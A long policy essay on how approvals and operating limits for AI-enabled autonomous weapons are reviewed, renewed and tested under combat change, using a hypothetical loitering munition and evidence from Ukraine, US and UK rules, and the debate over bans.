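Under the U.S. Department of Defense's 2023 directive, a modified version of an approved autonomous weapon can need a new two-stage senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from the approved ones. A revision ordered in June 2026 may have changed this rule.

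A new approval is needed only if the difference also puts the weapon outside the scope of the earlier one, so a vague approval lasts longer than a precise one. If officials had approved LM-1, the example munition, for "temperate regions", the approval would still hold after a snowfall. LM-1's actual envelope excludes snow, so a snowfall would put the weapon outside it.

The directive doesn't define "substantially". It also leaves a gap when only the enemy changes, because the clause refers to modified versions and variants. If the enemy adopts a new net and the army leaves LM-1 as it is, officials could argue that they don't need a new senior review. A separate clause partly fills this gap by requiring the armed services to monitor changes in a weapon's design or surroundings and identify when it needs more testing. That duty covers even weapons exempt from the senior review, but it doesn't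 necessarily lead to a new decision by senior officials.

After a software change, testers must check that critical safety features still work and must look for new operating states. For example, if engineers gave LM-1 a mode for pursuing vehicles that drive out of sight, that mode might need its own tests. These rules suit software with distinct modes, but retraining the recognition model may change which tractors LM-1 mistakes for tanks without adding a new mode.

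Tests before fielding must also show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Quick corrections protect civilians, but a faulty update released just as quickly could reach every unit within days.

### Material change or lifelong review

Article 36 applies to "new" weapons. Buchan argues that an existing weapon becomes new when it undergoes a material change, and reviewers must judge case by case whether a change is material. Software that defends a state's own networks needs another review if the state modifies it to pursue attackers into their networks. Making an AI-enabled drone smaller and lighter to save fuel does not require one. A change in the state's legal obligations also requires a new review, so a treaty on autonomous weapons could reopen many old approvals.

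Buchan rejects the view that reviewers must examine AI weapons continuously. Australia's official guide takes that broader view, and he quotes it as extending the review of autonomous weapons to the period "during its in-service use". He also cites the legal scholars Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders as supporters of review throughout a weapon's life. Britain said in 2016 that any change in a system's use or capability would lead to further review. Under that formula, sending an unmodified LM-1 to a desert could count as a change in use and lead to another review.

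Buchan's test fits the word "new" and spares reviewers from examining trivial changes. But someone has to recognise a material change, and with a learned model this may take the same tests that a review would require. Lifelong review keeps the reviewers involved, but they could approve hundreds of updates without looking closely at any.

An army could monitor the weapon continuously and reopen the legal review when the results cross a limit set in advance. For a weapon that uses machine learning, a change could sensibly be defined as material if it could worsen any result the reviewers relied on.

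### Weapons that learn in the field

A reusable drone that keeps learning in service soon differs from the one its reviewers approved. It might learn that aiming slightly ahead of a moving vehicle produces more hits.

One proposal, to review such weapons periodically in the field, is hard to reconcile with the purpose of Article 36, which is to keep unlawful weapons off the battlefield. If reviewers examine a new behaviour only after the drone has used it in combat, they are too late. Each review would therefore have to cover the drone's present behaviour and everything it could reasonably learn before the next review. Field reviews are permissible only if engineers can restrict the learning enough to make this possible, and the restrictions must be tighter where a wrong lesson could cause more unlawful harm.

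Under this approach, a drone could learn to aim better at the same targets without a new review, as long as the danger to civilians did not increase. It could not learn to fire closer to civilians than the reviewers had assumed, even if that helped it destroy more tanks. Engineers may struggle to allow the first change while preventing the second, because a single adjustment to the model could cause both.

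Each drone would also learn from its own missions, so an army with 200 drones could soon have 200 different models to review. The army could more simply freeze the model, collect recordings from all the drones, retrain one copy at a depot and test that copy before issuing it. Britain's military aviation regulator, the MAA (2025), recommends that early machine-learning models in aircraft stay fixed and operate within a defined ODD.

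### A procedure for renewal

For a frozen model such as LM-1's, renewal could follow five steps:

1. Log the software version, conditions, alarms, operator decisions and outcome of every mission.
2. Compare the conditions with the mix in the tests.
3. Suspend the weapon, entirely or in some conditions, if the results cross a preset threshold.
4. Retest it in the affected conditions.
5. Reissue the envelope with new limits, a version number and an expiry date.

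The comparison in the second step can give a warning before anyone sees a mistake. With error rates of 0.5% in clear air and 8% in smoke, LM-1 averages 2% or less only if smoke is present in at most a fifth of its encounters with objects it must not attack. If the logs from a new sector show smoke in 44 of the first 200 such encounters, or 22%, the share is over that limit, even if LM-1 has not yet struck anything it shouldn't have.

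A threshold for actual errors has to allow for chance. If the true error rate is 1%, LM-1 will wrongly select an average of two objects in 200 such encounters, including cases in which the operator cancels the strike. A rule that suspends LM-1 after five errors would then wrongly suspend it about one time in 20. If the true rate had risen to 3%, the same rule would suspend it about 72% of the time. The army could add a stricter rule that any confirmed strike on civilians suspends LM-1 in those conditions until investigators have explained the strike.

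CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) proposes that contracts list in advance the events that prompt a decision on retraining, such as falling performance or incident reports from operators, and name the person who decides. An army could also list the events that prompt a decision on suspending a weapon's approval, and name who makes it. As with the monitor's threshold, that person should be independent of both the maker and the unit using the weapon.

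Testers do not have to repeat every test for a new camouflage net. Four combinations of conditions are enough to pair the net once with every permitted level of ground cover, light, weather and smoke. If each combination requires 299 trials without an error, testers need 1,196 trials, or about 60 days at 20 a day. Showing only that the error rate is below 5% would take 236 trials, or about 12 days. That weaker result might justify a provisional approval if an operator confirmed every target.

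If engineers have also retrained the model, testers can check within hours whether it has become worse in familiar conditions by running recordings of earlier trials through the new version. But they can't test it this way against a net that first appeared last week, because they have no recordings of it.

The new envelope then has to replace the old one in the munitions, the commanders' checklist and the table of error rates. Otherwise a commander might consult results for a model the unit no longer uses.

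### What combat data reveal and hide

Images from combat show real camouflage, weather and tactics that a test range may not be able to reproduce. Some armies already have systems that could collect such data. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes Ukraine's Delta battlefield software, which shows units where drones are and streams live video with AI analysis. It also recommends that the American military analyse missions systematically to learn where autonomous systems fail.

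It is much harder to find out what a weapon hit or missed. LM-1's cameras are gone, and a second drone may film only smoke. If the model misses a tank, it raises no alert, so someone has to search the stored video to find the mistake. The army may never learn whether a truck that burned behind enemy lines was carrying ammunition or civilians.

These gaps can make a suspension rule useless. Suppose LM-1's error rate has tripled to 3%, but investigators confirm only a third of its errors. In 200 encounters they will record two errors on average, the same as for a munition with a 1% error rate if they confirm all of its errors. The five-error rule will then be no more likely to suspend LM-1 than the other munition.

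The surviving logs may also come mostly from the easier missions. Suppose LM-1 keeps its data link on 70 missions, with an error rate of 1%, and loses it to jamming on 30, with an error rate of 6%. If logs survive from 95% of the missions with a link and 20% of the jammed missions, and each mission has the same number of encounters, the recorded error rate will be 1.4%, while the true rate is 2.5%.

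Analysts should record an unconfirmed outcome as unknown, not as a success. If 60 of 100 strikes hit confirmed military targets, two hit the wrong object and 38 have unknown outcomes, the share of mistaken strikes is between 2% and 40%. That range is too wide to support a renewal, so the army also needs new trials in which testers know what every object is.

### Retraining as maintenance

The European Defence Agency said in 2025 that military AI needs updates too often to go through full qualification each time, according to CSIS's procurement paper. CSIS proposes a faster route for routine updates, including retraining on new data from the same operating domain. A new architecture, a new domain or a change in risk would count as a material change and would not qualify for the faster route.

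The volume of updates makes some such division necessary. According to CSIS, Ukraine alone fields around 400 types of drone. If a tenth of them carried learned models and received one update a month, reviewers would have to consider 480 updates a year.

But retraining within the same domain can introduce dangerous errors. Suppose engineers retrain LM-1 to recognise tanks under the new net, and the share it recognises rises from 60% to 90%. The model has partly learned to associate netting with tanks, so it now mistakes 6% of tractors under tarpaulins for tanks, up from 1%. If a tenth of tractors are covered, the error rate for all tractors rises only from 1% to 1.5%. An engineer who saw only the averages could easily classify the update as maintenance. Officials should see an update's results in each condition before deciding which route it takes, because a description of the update won't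 reveal such a problem.

Recent rules make changes easier to trace. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes an instruction, in force since 8 September, that requires software teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. Pentagon organisations must also keep monitoring the performance of AI-enabled capabilities in use, and a person must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. That approval is useful for code, but retraining may change only the model's internal numbers.

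Britain's JSP 936 requires teams to monitor AI "at an appropriate rate" and to continue assurance whenever they modify a model. CSIS finds that these duties have not yet become concrete contract terms, and warns that systems can deteriorate undetected without dedicated funding. Purchases are also getting faster. In April 2026 Britain opened a three-month route for software and AI, whereas contracts worth more than £20 million had previously taken 6.5 years on average.

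### Limits that widen in small steps

An army can also widen an envelope so gradually that no single step seems to need a review. If it raised LM-1's smoke limit five times and each change increased the error rate by 30%, the final error rate would be 3.7 times the original (1.3⁵).

The American directive offers some protection because it compares a modified weapon with the version the senior reviewers approved rather than the latest one, but someone still has to add up the changes. The army could require every request to show the total change since the last full review and how often commanders have used the exception procedure for the same limit. If they have needed ten exceptions for smoke, the limit or the weapon is probably wrong for that war.

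Use can also widen without any technical change. Tan notes that some weapons can operate fully autonomously and that only doctrine and policy keep an operator in charge of their targets, so a new order could quickly remove the operator. Tan also describes a dispute over the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone whose maker says a human operator should carry out its precision strikes. After a 2021 United Nations report described the drone's use without a data connection against convoys and retreating forces in Libya, some analysts concluded that it had operated autonomously, which the maker disputes. A reviewer who relies on an operator's control should therefore require a technical lock on the autonomous mode, so that turning on that mode requires a recorded software change.

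### Urgent fielding

In slides from 2023, the Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, warned that the armed services might field AI systems before testers could define and carry out adequate tests. The directive counts a prototype as fielded once troops have it for operational use, so even a prototype labeled an experiment must go through the review unless it receives an urgent-need waiver.

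The waiver can cover renewed reviews as well as first ones. It can also remove the senior officials' check that a monitoring system is in place, but another part of the directive still requires the armed services to monitor the weapon. The clause does not require officials to carry out the waived review later.

There was little public precedent for this process when the current directive appeared. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review (Breaking Defense, 2023). Either none had met the criteria or officials had waived the review for those that did.

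In a memorandum dated 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials who approve counter-drone systems to treat delays as operational risks, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026). The memorandum also aims to cut the wait for permission to operate tested and validated systems from months to days or weeks. That permission is not a legal review, and people can die if it is delayed while drones are attacking a base. The memorandum also creates a shared store of hazard assessments, which could help one base learn from another's problems. But officials who must count delay as a risk should also record the risk of an untested update.

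An urgent approval could start with a narrower envelope and expire after, say, 90 days unless the army produced the missing test results.

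## Whether combat makes operating limits illusory

Sceptics argue that operating limits cannot remain valid in combat, because engineers base them on tests and the enemy then changes the conditions until the tests no longer apply. The argument has five premises: combat produces conditions nobody listed, enemies look for failures within the listed conditions, their tactics change faster than testers can work, they can learn from the limits where to hide, and soldiers under pressure exceed the limits.

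Each premise weakens some kinds of limit more than others. Some limits rest on a prediction of how a weapon will behave. The approval for LM-1, the example munition, permits light rain and camouflage nets, which implies that its model can still distinguish tanks from tractors in those conditions. Other limits restrict the consequences if the prediction is wrong. LM-1 has one warhead, searches for 20 minutes and may not strike within 300 metres of the edge of its 3-by-3-kilometre box. It can therefore attack only one object, within an area of less than 6 square kilometres, however badly its model performs.

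Suppose a larger drone carries 12 missiles and flies over 40 tractors. With an error rate of 1%, it would wrongly select an average of 0.4 tractors. If a change in conditions raised the rate to 30%, it would wrongly select an average of 12 and have enough missiles to fire at that many. A limit of two engagements would cap the loss at two tractors whatever the error rate, and keeping the drone away from farms at harvest time could prevent any loss.

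However, a limit that contains the harm from an indiscriminate weapon does not make the weapon lawful. The rule of distinction applies to every attack, so a commander who expects LM-1 to strike at random cannot justify the launch on the grounds that it will strike only once.

### Conditions nobody listed

Drafters can list only the factors they know about and consider relevant. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* gives the example of the X2, a drone made by the American company Skydio. It was designed to US military requirements from the early 2010s, which assumed operations in places such as Iraq and Afghanistan, where there was little or no jamming, so its radio used fixed frequencies. In Ukraine in 2022, Russian jamming cut the drone's links and shortened its range.

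Skydio's staff had warned of this problem, but the requirements left it out. If the drone's written operating limits had listed it as untested against jamming, buyers would have known what to expect. The case therefore supports writing limits down as much as doubting them.

In the laboratory, Shaya's radar networks lost most of their accuracy when the viewing angle changed by 45°, and brighter photographs caused a similar loss in one of Guérin and colleagues' experiments. The researchers could measure these effects because they chose the changes, but nobody can measure in advance the effect of a change they haven't thought of.

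Evidence from the battlefield is mostly testimony. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, an officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces says that in battlefield tests, drones with AI regularly missed targets that good pilots could see, even though engineers had trained the model on footage of Russian tanks. He gives no figures, and he is describing missed targets rather than strikes on the wrong ones. The article also quotes a developer whose model identifies Russian vehicles with "over 80% certainty", but that figure seems to be the model's own confidence, which can be high when the answer is wrong.

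People often reply, correctly, that all weapons and soldiers meet conditions they were not prepared for, and that the law does not ban them for it. But learned weapons fail differently. A guided shell that loses its satellite signal still falls roughly where the gunners pointed the gun, whereas a munition that mistakes a tractor for a target may fly several kilometres to hit it. A soldier who is unsure about a shape under a tarpaulin can wait, move closer or ask someone. A hundred munitions running the same model will also tend to make the same mistake, whereas soldiers make different ones. Human judgement does not guarantee correct identification either. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that they had mistaken for a fighter.

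The first premise is therefore largely right about predictive limits, but it applies much less to containing ones. An unfamiliar net may confuse LM-1's model, but LM-1 still has only one warhead and its timer keeps running. The exception is a limit on civilian presence, which contains harm only if the commander's information is right. Combat can make that information wrong, for example when families flee along an unexpected route.

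### Failures inside the listed conditions

A weapon's average error rate in tests predicts its error rate in combat only if conditions occur without regard to the weapon's weaknesses, but an enemy will try to create the conditions in which it does worst. Suppose testers try LM-1 in 16 combinations of conditions, and its error rate is 0.4% in 15 of them and 10% in the other, for an average of 1%. An enemy who can produce the bad combination at will can raise the error rate to 10% without LM-1 ever leaving its envelope.

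Russian forces tried something similar after Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian drone attack on their airfields in June 2025. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War told Euromaidan Press that the Russians painted their aircraft differently and put tyres on them, which might confuse a drone that had learned what the aircraft normally look like. Stepanenko did not say whether this worked. A bomber disguised this way, on an airfield in daylight, would still be inside almost any operating envelope.

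A reviewer can partly answer this premise by judging the weapon on its worst tested combination instead of its average, and by excluding any combination that fails. Testers can also hire people to play the enemy and look for weak spots. But LM-1 may still operate in the other 1,008 permitted combinations, and the enemy has more time and a stronger motive to search them than testers do. A runtime monitor may not help, since the enemy could learn to cause the exits that the monitor misses.

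Most deception aims to protect the enemy's equipment. Camouflage makes a weapon overlook a tank, and a decoy makes it waste a warhead. Both hurt the attacking army but don't necessarily harm civilians, and the danger to civilians is often indirect. If the real tanks are well hidden, a farm vehicle may become the closest match to a tank in the area. Engineers may also respond to camouflage by making the model report tanks more readily, so that it selects more tractors too. And an enemy may put decoys near houses, as it may do with real equipment.

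An enemy can attack some of the limits meant to contain an autonomous weapon. Spoofing its navigation can take it outside its permitted area, but the limits set by an onboard clock or a single warhead are much harder to defeat.

### The pace of change in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides most of the evidence on how fast tactics change. *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt* (2024), given to American lawmakers, cites several intervals for these changes from Jack Watling, a land warfare specialist at the British think tank RUSI. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports an estimate by the drone analyst Samuel Bendett, and Defense.info's *Russian Learning from Ukrainian Drone Warfare* estimates how far Russia lags behind Ukrainian innovations. Dates for particular equipment come from Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures*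 (2026) and the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

| Change | Interval | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A new weapon passes its peak as countermeasures appear | About 2 weeks | Patt |
| Excalibur guided shells go from 70% effective to 6% | 6 weeks | Patt |
| A radio needs reprogramming or replacing | About 3 months | Patt |
| Each side develops new drones and new defences against them | 2 weeks to 3 months | CEPA |
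| Russia responds to a Ukrainian innovation | 3 to 6 months | Defense.info |
| Russia's Tyuvik attack drone goes from first presentation to series production | 11 months, to May 2025 | Institute for the Study of War |
| Russian guided bombs go from 8-element to 12-element anti-jamming antennas | 13 months, to April 2025 | Militarnyi |

Tactics and settings can change within weeks, while new hardware takes about a year. Some of the figures are uncertain. For example, a Washington Post article carried by the Sun Journal cites confidential Ukrainian assessments in which Excalibur's success rate fell below 10% "over a period of months", which is slower than Patt's six weeks. More importantly, none of these intervals measures how quickly an enemy can defeat a learned model's recognition of targets, for instance by disguising a tank, which is a different problem from jamming a satellite receiver.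 The table is good evidence that conditions in the war change quickly, but weaker evidence of how long LM-1's test results would remain valid.

A rough calculation shows what is at stake. If an enemy introduces a new net at regular intervals, and testers start work on the day each one appears, then

share of the time with current results = (interval between changes − testing time) ÷ interval between changes.

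Testing LM-1 against a new net takes about 12 days to show an error rate below 5%, and 60 days to show one below 1%. If the enemy changes nets every 90 days, the army has the 5% result for the current net 87% of the time and the 1% result 33% of the time. If the enemy changes them every 14 days, the army has the 5% result for only two days out of each 14 and never has the 1% result. These figures are optimistic in assuming that testers get a sample of the net on the first day. They are also too pessimistic in one respect, because an enemy rarely re-equips a whole front at once, and the older results still hold wherever the older nets remain.

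An army can try to update its systems faster. According to Patt, Ukrainian units that can reprogram their own drones achieve about 50% efficiency, while units that depend on companies for changes struggle to reach 20%. CSIS reports that Ukrainian developers also train small models on small datasets, which they can update quickly. But both examples concern military effectiveness. Faster updates also shorten the time that safety evidence stays valid, because a unit that retrains its model every two weeks has a new model to test every two weeks.

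LSE IDEAS (2026), a foreign-policy centre at the London School of Economics, published an argument that the side that innovates faster than its opponent adapts wins such a contest. If that is right, an army that always waits for full test results may lose. It would do better to treat the two kinds of limit separately. When the test results for target recognition go out of date, the army can require an operator to confirm each target until testers update them. It does not have to retest the 20-minute limit, because changes to the enemy's nets do not affect a time limit.

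### What autonomy does against jamming

Changing combat conditions can favor autonomous functions. Jamming defeats a drone by cutting its link to the pilot, but a drone that can steer itself over the last stretch no longer needs the link there. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from about 10–20% to 70–80%. Trench Art, a publication that covers the war, dates the large-scale use of AI guidance to 2025 for short-range drones and to 2026 for the fixed-wing drones that strike deeper behind the front.

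One Ukrainian kit, ZIR, can lock on to a target from 1 kilometre away and steer to within about 90 centimetres of its aim point. The CSIS study relied on interviews with manufacturers and officials, who have reasons to be positive. The success rates measure whether a drone arrived within what Ukrainian forces consider a "reasonable radius", not whether it had picked the right target. The same study still lists decoys, camouflage, fog, rain, snow, darkness and dense cities as serious problems for target recognition. There is therefore good evidence that a drone can follow a target its pilot has chosen, but much weaker evidence that a weapon can choose one itself.

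Forces can also counter jamming without autonomy. Ukraine's National Guard has turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which gives an enemy no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* that their share of the drones it uses has risen from about a fifth to 70%. A cable limits where a drone can fly, but it keeps a person in control. Where cable drones could do the job, a commander would find it harder to argue that jamming left no choice but to use an autonomous weapon.

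Accuracy can also recover after a countermeasure has reduced it. The Ukrainian outlet Texty.org.ua used satellite images to study craters from Russian guided bombs, which steer by satellite. On one part of the front in June 2025, 285 of 704 craters lay outside open fields, about 1.3 times the roughly 218 expected by chance. On another part of the front in May to July 2026, the ratio was between nearly two and 3.5. The researchers attribute the increase to better antennas. Militarnyi reports that they also saw accuracy slip slightly between May and July, perhaps because Ukrainian jamming was adapting. The researchers did not know what the bombs were aimed at, so the ratios are only a rough guide. Still, a certificate from 2025 would have been wrong about these bombs in 2026, even though they had become more accurate.

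### What the enemy learns from the limits

An enemy who knows that LM-1 may not operate in snow or near civilians will be tempted to park tanks in the snow or beside a village. To defend against this, a state could publish the kinds of limit it uses but classify the values. According to CSIS, Ukraine already encrypts the AI software on its drones because an enemy can copy captured hardware within weeks but needs much longer to decipher encrypted code.

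Even if the code is encrypted, a weapon's behaviour can reveal its operating limits. Suppose there is mist on a fifth of days and LM-1 never flies in it. If an army without that limit used LM-1 equally in all weather, the chance of 14 missions with no misty flights would be under 5% (0.8¹⁴). An observant enemy could therefore work out the limit within a few weeks.

Conservative margins are a better answer. Suppose LM-1's model starts to fail when smoke hides 55% of a vehicle, and the approval sets the limit at 40%. An enemy who discovers the limit can shelter tanks behind slightly thicker smoke, but still does not know how much smoke would cause a mistaken strike. The army loses targets for LM-1, but civilians are no worse off. The army can still attack those tanks with an operator-guided missile, because LM-1's limits do not apply to it.

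The same is largely true of hiding beside civilians. Every army knows that the law requires attackers to consider civilian harm, and an unscrupulous army can exploit this requirement whatever weapon it faces. Additional Protocol I forbids using civilians to shield military objectives, but attackers must still respect those civilians' protection when the other side breaks that rule.

The fourth premise is therefore mainly a military objection, with one exception. The list of countermeasures that testers have tried is more dangerous in enemy hands than a limit on weather, because it shows which others might still work. Keeping that list secret is sensible, but greater secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check that the envelope protects civilians.

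### Pressure to exceed the limits

The fifth premise concerns Ukraine's shortage of soldiers. A drone developer for the National Guard told Euromaidan Press that an autonomous weapon would let one operator control several strikes at once. Limits that require an operator to approve each target take away much of that advantage, and an army will be most tempted to drop them when it is losing.

Governments may also loosen rules when they are not in such trouble. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says that a Pentagon memo in January apparently dropped the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when operators use autonomous weapons. This is uncertain, because a memo that sets priorities does not necessarily replace a directive. But the memo clearly aims to speed up adoption, and Patt had already complained to Congress that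 the Pentagon can take months or years to approve software.

This premise weakens the case for containing limits more than the other premises do. A ban on operating in heavy rain prevents a few missions, but a ban on searching for more than 20 minutes, over more than 9 square kilometres or near any civilians restricts almost every mission. Commanders therefore have more reason to want the second kind of ban relaxed.

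Tesla's experience with Autopilot suggests that technical locks help. But the Ukrainian units that do best are those that can change their own software, and a unit that can retrain a model may also be able to delete a time limit. Designers would have to put the limits in a separate component that units cannot alter, while leaving the recognition software open to updates.

Forces under pressure do not always loosen their limits. The RAF, for example, asked for a person to guide the Brimstone missile. According to CSIS, Ukrainian forces want as much autonomy as possible, but people still decide whether to engage. Part of the reason is practical, since soldiers also worry about friendly fire. Outsiders cannot count how often units exceed their limits, so the claim that combat makes those limits illusory is plausible but unmeasured.

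### Where present practice meets less novelty

Most autonomous weapons in service today rely on limits that contain their use, such as keeping civilians out of the area, and many are fixed in place. The ICRC takes these practices as evidence that militaries already restrict autonomous weapons to comply with the law, though it does not think the restrictions work equally well everywhere.

Such uses also involve fewer surprises. A merchant ship is unlikely to set off a weapon that looks for the sound, shape and course of a particular submarine, and very little civilian traffic flies low and fast towards a warship. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that objections to one kind of military AI often do not apply to another, and that whether forces may use a system usually depends more on the context and limits of use than on the system itself. On that view, the sceptical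 argument may hold for a munition that hunts for trucks near a town but not for a gun that shoots down missiles at sea.

Air defences still face new kinds of threat. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that in 2026 Russia stepped up its attacks with conventional and jet-powered drones, while Ukraine developed interceptor drones. *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) reports that Ukraine was bringing down 55% of the jet drones by late September. A rule that treats slow objects as drones and fast ones as aircraft or missiles would need revising to account for jet-powered drones. Friendly aircraft are also present in most air battles, and the Patriot and Gettysburg shootdowns happened during the kind of defensive work that is supposed to be simple.

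The ICRC's warning that these constraints are loosening also covers swarms, which especially weaken containing limits. A hundred LM-1s can make a hundred strikes, so a cap on each munition does little to limit the total unless the approval also caps the whole operation. Munitions that respond to one another may also behave in ways that tests of a single munition would not show. The ICRC thinks a commander could foresee the effects of a complex swarm based on machine learning only as probabilities, and that such a weapon would probably be indiscriminate by nature.

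### Bounded use or prohibition

Most participants in the debate want some limits, but they disagree about whether limits on use are enough and whether a treaty should impose them.

American policy relies on bounded use, and the directive does not rule out any class of target in advance. The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), which the Dutch government set up, also emphasises conditions of use. Its *Responsible by Design* (2025) proposes a framework with legal, ethical, operational, spatial and temporal parameters, although it recommends a red line for AI in decisions about nuclear weapons. In the foreword, two Dutch ministers acknowledge the sceptics' main worry, that training data may not match the situation on the ground and that adversaries may manipulate the algorithms.

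The ICRC would go further and ban autonomous weapons that target people, and its reasons show what an operating envelope cannot cover. A soldier laying down a rifle and a soldier raising one to fire can look alike to a sensor. States also disagree about what a white flag means. Belgium and France treat it as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a wish to negotiate. No drafter could turn this into a list of tested conditions. Limits on area and duration would not solve the problem either, because a weapon that stays within its permitted area for 20 minutes can still kill people who are trying to surrender. Using such weapons in large numbers could amount to denying quarter, the crime of fighting so that nobody survives.

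The history of landmines is the best precedent for prohibition. In 1980 states agreed to restrict mines, and in 1996 they tightened the rules, requiring fencing, monitoring and limits on how long mines stay active. Most states judged these containing limits inadequate, and in 1997 they banned mines that a person sets off. The ban left out mines designed for vehicles, which states still regulate through restrictions. The precedent therefore supports different rules for weapons aimed at people and weapons aimed at equipment, which is roughly what the ICRC proposes.

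The ICRC counts the 1868 ban on certain exploding bullets and the 1990s ban on blinding lasers among the most successful weapons bans, because states agreed to them before the weapons were widely used. It says anti-personnel mines survive partly because some military powers will not give them up before their rivals do. The same reluctance could defeat a ban on autonomous weapons, particularly now that Russia and Ukraine are racing to develop them.

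Human Rights Watch supports a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. It argues that these weapons cannot read subtle signs of people's intentions, and that their opacity would make it hard to hold anyone responsible. The bounded-use camp can reply that a weapon limited to tanks in an empty field does not need to read intentions. That reply holds only while the field stays empty and the army uses the weapon only against tanks, so it depends more on the fifth premise than on the software.

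Governments were due to return to the question in Geneva on 16–20 November 2026 to discuss a possible basis for a future agreement. Travers (2026), in *Regulating 'Killer Robots'*, asked beforehand whether the meeting would be "another missed opportunity".
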